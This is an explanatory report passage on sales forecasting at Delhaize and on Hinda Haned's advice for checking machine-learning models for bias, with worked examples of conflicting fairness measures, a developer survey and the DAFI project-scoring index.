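Newer methods also address the confusion over accuracy. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström et al., 2025) combines explanations with confidence intervals for the predictions of any regression model. Unlike a RETRO score of 0.8, a range such as "€950,000 to €1,150,000, with 90% confidence" gives a planner an estimate of sales in euros, and the company can later check whether about nine in ten such ranges contained the true figure.

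### Exceptions at Delhaize Belgium

De Bie and colleagues suggested that RETRO could run in the background and show a plot only when a forecast scored below a threshold. Delhaize in Belgium now divides work between software and staff in a similar way, though no public source links its system to Haned's methods. Its SymphonyAI software proposes daily orders for five distribution centres and the 600 affiliated stores, and can process routine orders automatically while sending riskier ones to staff. Retail Optimiser's *Delhaize optimises forecasts with AI from Symphony AI* traces the software to a system that Delhaize Group chose in 2009, and describes the recent change as a switch to AI-based forecasting models.

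The supplier, SymphonyAI (2026), reports in *Delhaize BeLux Achieves Up to 90% Forecast Accuracy* that weekly accuracy at the distribution centres is 80–85% for dry and frozen goods and 85–90% for fresh ones. These figures exclude promotional periods, when demand is hardest to predict. SymphonyAI also reports that accuracy for the affiliated stores rose by about five percentage points on average.

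About 20% of the distribution centres' order proposals go through without human involvement, and Delhaize aims for 50%. Staff change around 10% of the dry-goods orders they review and 20% of the fresh ones. If the automatic share is the same for both, they review 80 of every 100 proposals in each category and change 8 in dry goods and 16 in fresh. SymphonyAI attributes these low rates of change to the quality of the proposals. The rates would also be low if busy reviewers approved most orders without much thought, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

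Store managers check a handful of products a day on handheld devices, mainly large orders and nearly empty shelves, where a mistake would be costly or urgent. A retailer could also use RETRO to pick out forecasts for which the model has little relevant experience. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, recommends that a review queue show why each item is in it, and that the system keep the original forecast alongside any change and the reason for it. A company could use these records to check whether its reviewers improve on the model. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites earlier research in which store staff could improve results by changing automated orders, but notes that overrides can also have unintended consequences.

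After a cyberattack on Ahold Delhaize on 11 October 2026, Delhaize had to work without its usual systems and supplied its stores based on order volumes from recent weeks (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Delhaize supply chain still disrupted following cyberattack*). A spokesperson said that shelves were well stocked. Repeating recent orders is also a forecasting method, and any store manager can follow it. From 16 October, stores could place their own orders again through an older system (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Delhaize resumes online orders after cyberattack*).

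## Fairness checks and what stops companies from making them

An accurate, well-explained model can still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose a sales model forecasts well overall but tends to underestimate sales at stores in poorer districts. Those stores would get too few staff and too little stock, and their customers would find emptier shelves. MC-BRP and RETRO-VIZ work on one forecast at a time, so neither would reveal this pattern.

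Haned's views on fairness appear mainly in three sources, which all contain general advice: the inaugural lecture, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable Data Science* (2019); an essay by Bilgin and Haned, *A Practitioner’s Perspective on Fairness in AI* (2020); and the slides on algorithmic bias from April 2021.

### How bias gets into a model

In the lecture, Haned defines bias as "systematic errors that create unfair outcomes" and uses researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between two kinds of harm. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group. Haned's examples include "who gets a discount". A harm of representation occurs when a system reinforces a group's inferior position, for instance if a shop's website recommended cleaning products only to women.

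The 2021 slides sort bias by its origin, using a scheme Haned simplified from work by Suresh and Guttag. The retail examples here are not from the slides. Historical bias reflects inequality in society, and even accurate data will contain it. If a chain has mostly promoted men to store manager, a model trained on its promotions will favour men. Representation bias arises when the training data include too few people from some groups. If a chain trains a model of shopping habits on data from its app, the data will include little about customers without a smartphone. Measurement bias arises when the data contain only a stand-in for what the analyst wants to know. A retailer may want to know who would use a discount but record only who has redeemed one, so customers who never received an offer will look uninterested.

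These causes need different remedies. Data on more customers could correct the app's blind spot, but more promotion records from the same chain would only confirm that the chain favors men.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

The lecture's measure of fairness is statistical parity, which requires that members of two groups have the same chance of a favourable prediction. An appendix to the 2021 slides lists a method for achieving equalized odds, a measure that also takes into account what people would actually do. Among customers who would use a discount, the same share of each group must receive one, and the same must hold among customers who would not use it.

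In an example from Haned's lecture, 80% of one group and 20% of another get a positive outcome, and an intervention changes both figures to 50%. The table applies these percentages to an invented model that gives discounts to two groups of ten customers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who would use a discount | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Discounts from a perfectly accurate model | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
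| Discounts after the intervention | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Users who get one after the intervention | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Non-users who get one after the intervention | 0 of 2 | 3 of 8 |

The accurate model satisfies equalized odds because, in both groups, every user gets a discount and no non-user does. It violates statistical parity because group A gets four times as many discounts as group B. The intervention achieves parity but violates equalized odds, because a user in group A can now miss out while every user in group B still gets a discount. Haned asks in the lecture what the intervention costs but doesn't give a figure. The retailer still hands out ten discounts, but customers use only seven of them.

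A better model would not remove the conflict. Let *t* be the share of users who get a discount and *f* the share of non-users who do. Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so the overall rates are

Group A: 0.8*t* + 0.2*f*

Group B: 0.2*t* + 0.8*f*

These are equal only if *t* = *f*, meaning users are no more likely than non-users to get a discount, and the retailer could do just as well by giving out discounts at random.

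The choice between the measures depends on why the groups differ. If group B rarely uses discounts because past offers were for products its members don't buy, equalized odds would preserve the effects of that neglect. If its members care less about price, parity would take discounts from three people who want them and give them to three who don't. Haned's stated principle is to avoid bias "even if it is supported by data", which favours parity when the difference comes from past discrimination. But the lecture also calls fairness "a political construct: someone decides", and software cannot make that decision for a company.

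### The steps Haned recommends

Haned has not set out a single procedure. Put in order of a project's stages, the advice in the three sources is as follows:

1. Before building anything, ask whether the task needs an automated system at all. The 2021 slides add five more questions: whether the system is transparent, what harm it could do, which outcomes would be fair or unfair, when and how it fails, and who is responsible for its errors.
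2. Bring the technical and business teams together, and keep them talking throughout the project. Bilgin and Haned give the reason that the real-world effects of a system can be hard to interpret.
3. Test the model for bias. The essay points to Google's What-If Tool, with which a user can change inputs and watch the predictions change, and to IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software library that calculates fairness measures.
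4. If there is bias, reduce it in the data, the algorithm or the predictions.
5. Invite outsiders to look for problems. Bilgin and Haned suggest "bias bounties", which pay developers for finding bias in the way that software companies pay for reports of security flaws.
6. After launch, follow the long-term effects on people.

Step 4 has three versions. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to group B customers who used a discount. In-processing adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, which makes treatment more equal but errors slightly larger. Post-processing adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model, for example by lowering the score that group B customers need to qualify.

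According to the slides, such algorithms exist only for classification. That claim was already too strong in 2021, because *Fair Regression*, by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, had presented algorithms for regression in 2019. A retailer could also start with a simpler check on its sales forecasts, such as comparing their average error in poorer and richer districts. This would require public neighbourhood statistics but no personal data about customers.

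Step 6 matters because an intervention can backfire. The lecture cites *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, in which Liu and colleagues showed that lending more to a disadvantaged group can harm it if many of the new borrowers default and their credit scores fall.

The order of the steps also matters. Haned observes in the slides that most companies mitigate bias after a system has already made decisions about people. According to the abstract in Vitt's notice for the 2021 panel, the most fundamental question is whether anyone should build potentially harmful automated systems, rather than how to fix their bias.

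Haned does not specify who should carry out most of these steps. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, more recent guidance from the Dutch national human rights institute recommends a team with at least a legal expert, a domain expert and a data scientist. The institute drew on a report by the researcher Weerts, and also concluded from it that assessing bias alone may not be enough.

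### Why Haned puts end users at the centre

The argument for starting from end users came partly from the forecasting work. In the lecture, Haned presented the MC-BRP result that explanations improved understanding but not trust, and concluded that "explanations are not enough". Data scientists, managers and end users want to know different things about a model, such as how to improve it, whether to trust it and when it fails. Haned added another question, "How can I change the outcomes?"

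A counterfactual explanation answers that question by giving the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a chosen prediction. In Haned's example, a model forecasts 5,000 transactions for next week, and a user asks what would bring the forecast down to 4,000. The answer is to stop offering free weekend delivery. In the lecture, Haned quotes a warning by Miller and colleagues that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users.

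The University of Amsterdam's *Hinda Haned Ingaugural Lecture* lists citizens, customers, doctors and policy makers among the end users whom Haned wants to put at the centre. For a supermarket, these would include shoppers, who might ask two of the lecture's questions, "Why this discount?" or "Why was I rejected?" Shoppers can point out harms that analysts would not think of. But a shopper who gets no discount cannot see who else got one, and may never suspect that a whole group is missing out. Listening to users therefore cannot replace comparing groups, which companies find difficult.

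### The obstacles

Haned names these obstacles to fairness work:

| Obstacle | Source |
|---|---|
| Data scientists do not know customers' ethnicity, gender or other sensitive attributes | Lecture, essay, 2021 slides |
| Nobody knows the true outcome against which to judge a decision | Lecture, essay, 2021 slides |
| Fairness conflicts with managers' goals or the model's usefulness | Lecture, 2021 slides |
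| Regulation limits what a company can do | Lecture |
| Nobody monitors the effect of an intervention over time | Lecture |
| Researchers have tested fairness tools under unrealistic conditions | Essay |
| Results change with the make-up of the dataset and its preparation | 2021 slides |
| For pay gaps, data quality is poor and suitable tools are lacking | Haned's website |

The first obstacle is the most serious. Bilgin and Haned explain that, for legal or confidentiality reasons, companies cannot put sensitive attributes into a model, but that other features may correlate with them. In the discount example, suppose that groups A and B live in different postcodes. A model that uses only the postcode could still give discounts to 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Analysts could not calculate those percentages without data on group membership. A retailer could ask some customers to volunteer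 this information for testing only, but the volunteers might not be typical.

The second obstacle is that a retailer can see whether a customer used a discount, but never learns whether someone who didn't get one would have used it. This makes equalized odds hard to check even when the groups are known. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it requires only a count of who got a discount in each group.

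The complaint about unrealistic tests concerns public datasets such as COMPAS, which contains records of American defendants, and German Credit, which contains records of loan applicants. Both include sensitive attributes, so a researcher can find a bias and correct it. Bilgin and Haned would like companies to share realistic data with universities in a form that protects confidentiality.

Pay-gap analysis is different because an employer usually knows its employees' gender. Haned identifies poor data and a lack of transparent tools as the two obstacles, citing experience as a data scientist without naming an employer, and has published some basic code for the analysis. Even a complete payroll would not show whether pay was equal if job titles and working hours were unreliable, since equal pay means equal pay for equal work.

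### What developers report

Haned's list comes from personal experience, so it helps to compare it with answers from a larger group. *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, by Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, reports a survey with 155 valid responses from people who build machine-learning systems, mostly software engineers and data scientists. The survey covered 28 practices, ranging from interviews about what fairness requires to monitoring after launch. The researchers split the practices among three questionnaires, so 47 to 56 people rated each one on its effect on fairness, how often developers use it and how much effort it takes.

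Respondents thought all 28 practices helped. The four most used were all ways of preparing data, such as balancing the groups in a dataset. Respondents rated interviews, surveys and focus groups to establish what fairness requires among the practices with the most impact. These were also among the three that required the most effort, and respondents rated their use as only average. This fits Haned's view that companies should involve people outside the technical team, and suggests why they may not. Respondents did not agree about how often a model's outcomes are analysed after launch, which gives only weak support to Haned's complaint about monitoring.

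The survey offers less evidence on conflicts with business goals. One respondent wrote that thorough fairness work is "often at odds with business priorities, where quick solutions are preferred", but the questionnaire had no question about what prevents people from using a practice. Voria and colleagues suggest that limited resources, awareness and organisational support are barriers, but this is their interpretation of the ratings.

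The popularity of data balancing in the survey is compatible with Haned's main obstacle, missing sensitive attributes. Developers must know who belongs to which ethnic group to balance the groups in a dataset, and respondents were rating practices in a setting where that information is available. The survey illustrated every practice with COMPAS, one of the datasets that Bilgin and Haned criticise as unrealistic, and its example of data balancing was to increase the number of Black people in the data. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary data balancing, which developers often use for reasons unrelated to fairness. The survey does not show how often missing attributes prevent a fairness check.

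The sample also has limits. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and about two-thirds were aged 30 or under. Only 4–5% of answers were "I have no idea", even though the list included specialised techniques such as mutation testing for unfairness. Voria and colleagues take this as a sign of expertise, but some respondents may have been guessing.

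### What Ahold Delhaize has said

In July 2020, a month after Bilgin and Haned's essay, the company's chief executive, Frans Muller, told a conference that algorithms can be biased because of their design or training data, and that unbalanced development teams increase the risk (Snoeck, 2020, *Ahold Delhaize CEO warns for 'harmful' algorithms*). The company was therefore trying to make its teams representative of its 55 million weekly customers. According to the Dutch-language trade site Computable, Muller also warned that a bad algorithm spreads faster than a bad rule based on human judgement, and wanted to recruit behavioural scientists, sociologists and philosophers.

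Muller and Haned explain the source of bias in similar ways, but Muller's remedy, a varied team, is much narrower. Such a team may be quicker to notice that a model trained on app data leaves out people without smartphones, but it could not tell whether one group gets 80% of the discounts unless someone measured it. Neither report mentions a test, a fairness measure or a person responsible for the results.

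Six years later, Ahold Delhaize's *Transforming retail* (2026) described the company's AI without mentioning bias or fairness. Two managers at Albert Heijn say they start from a problem and use the simplest technology that solves it, an approach they call "have problem, seek solution". Haned similarly asks first whether a task needs an automated system.

They also describe consulting the employees who would use the tools. Before building an AI assistant for store staff, the company released a test app in which people answered the staff's questions, and found that most questions were about products. The developers had expected staff to want voice control, but young employees found the idea embarrassing. When Albert Heijn introduced an app that tells bakery staff what to bake, it held information evenings at every store and changed the app in response to feedback. These are good examples of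 user involvement, but they were meant to make the tools useful and get staff to adopt them, and a tool that its users like can still treat other people unfairly.

The same account describes an algorithm that every 15 minutes reconsiders discounts on products near their expiry date. The discounts apply to products rather than individual shoppers, which avoids the kind of unfairness in the invented example. Discounts could still differ between neighbourhoods if some stores regularly have more surplus stock.

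Ahold Delhaize's *Annual Report 2025* lists "the ethical use of AI" among additional risks that the company monitors, along with pension obligations and insurance coverage. It is not one of the 12 principal risks, though data privacy is. In November 2025, the company's web page on AI listed uses such as product search and demand forecasting but did not discuss fairness.

No fairness review of an Ahold Delhaize model appears to be public. One would most likely be in the research of AIRLab, the company's former joint laboratory with the University of Amsterdam. AIRLab worked at Albert Heijn and the online shop bol.com, according to ICAI's *Interview with Arezoo Sarvi about AIRLab Amsterdam* (2024). The company may run checks without publishing them, because a report of bias could lead to complaints or lawsuits.

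### Scoring whether a project can work

Haned's later work returns to the question of whether to build a system at all, but with more emphasis on usefulness. In *Introducing DAFI* (2024), Haned argues that responsible AI has treated functionality "as an afterthought". One example is a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images. The reviewers found that none of the models was of potential clinical use, so a hospital would gain nothing from making them fair.

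The Data Analytics Functionality Index (DAFI) is a questionnaire that gives a project a score on each of four indicators:

- utility, or how well the organisation has defined its business question
- feasibility, or whether the project fits the organisation's strategy and operations
- measurability, or whether anyone can act on the results
- verifiability, or whether anyone can validate the system

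An overall score then places the project in one of three categories: high potential, moderate potential that requires preparation, or high risk, in which case the organisation should consider postponing it. Haned compares the result to Nutri-Score, the letter grade on European food packaging. The slides do not include the questions or the method for combining the four scores.

They describe three cases. A clothing company used DAFI to compare three suppliers' AI products for customer service. The products scored A, C and C. The chief executive of a retail company said afterwards that "the real win was the deeper dive into our data governance", and that the score merely reflected the progress. A government-affiliated agency assessed a fraud-detection system with low verifiability and concluded that it should improve the model and invest in monitoring.

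The remaining case was a succession-planning tool, which helps an employer choose future managers. It received a B overall, with high utility but low measurability and verifiability. Haned considered the risk of unintended bias high and recommended an impact assessment before deployment. Fairness is not one of the four indicators, so a manager who looked only at the B could miss the most serious problem. Haned acknowledges that the index oversimplifies and advises using it with other measures.

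These cases show that DAFI can start a useful discussion, but not that its scores predict anything. Haned, who designed the index, presented all three cases, and the slides do not show whether the A-rated product worked better than the alternatives would have. A proper test would involve scoring many projects before they start and checking later which ones solved their problem, but no such test appears to be public.
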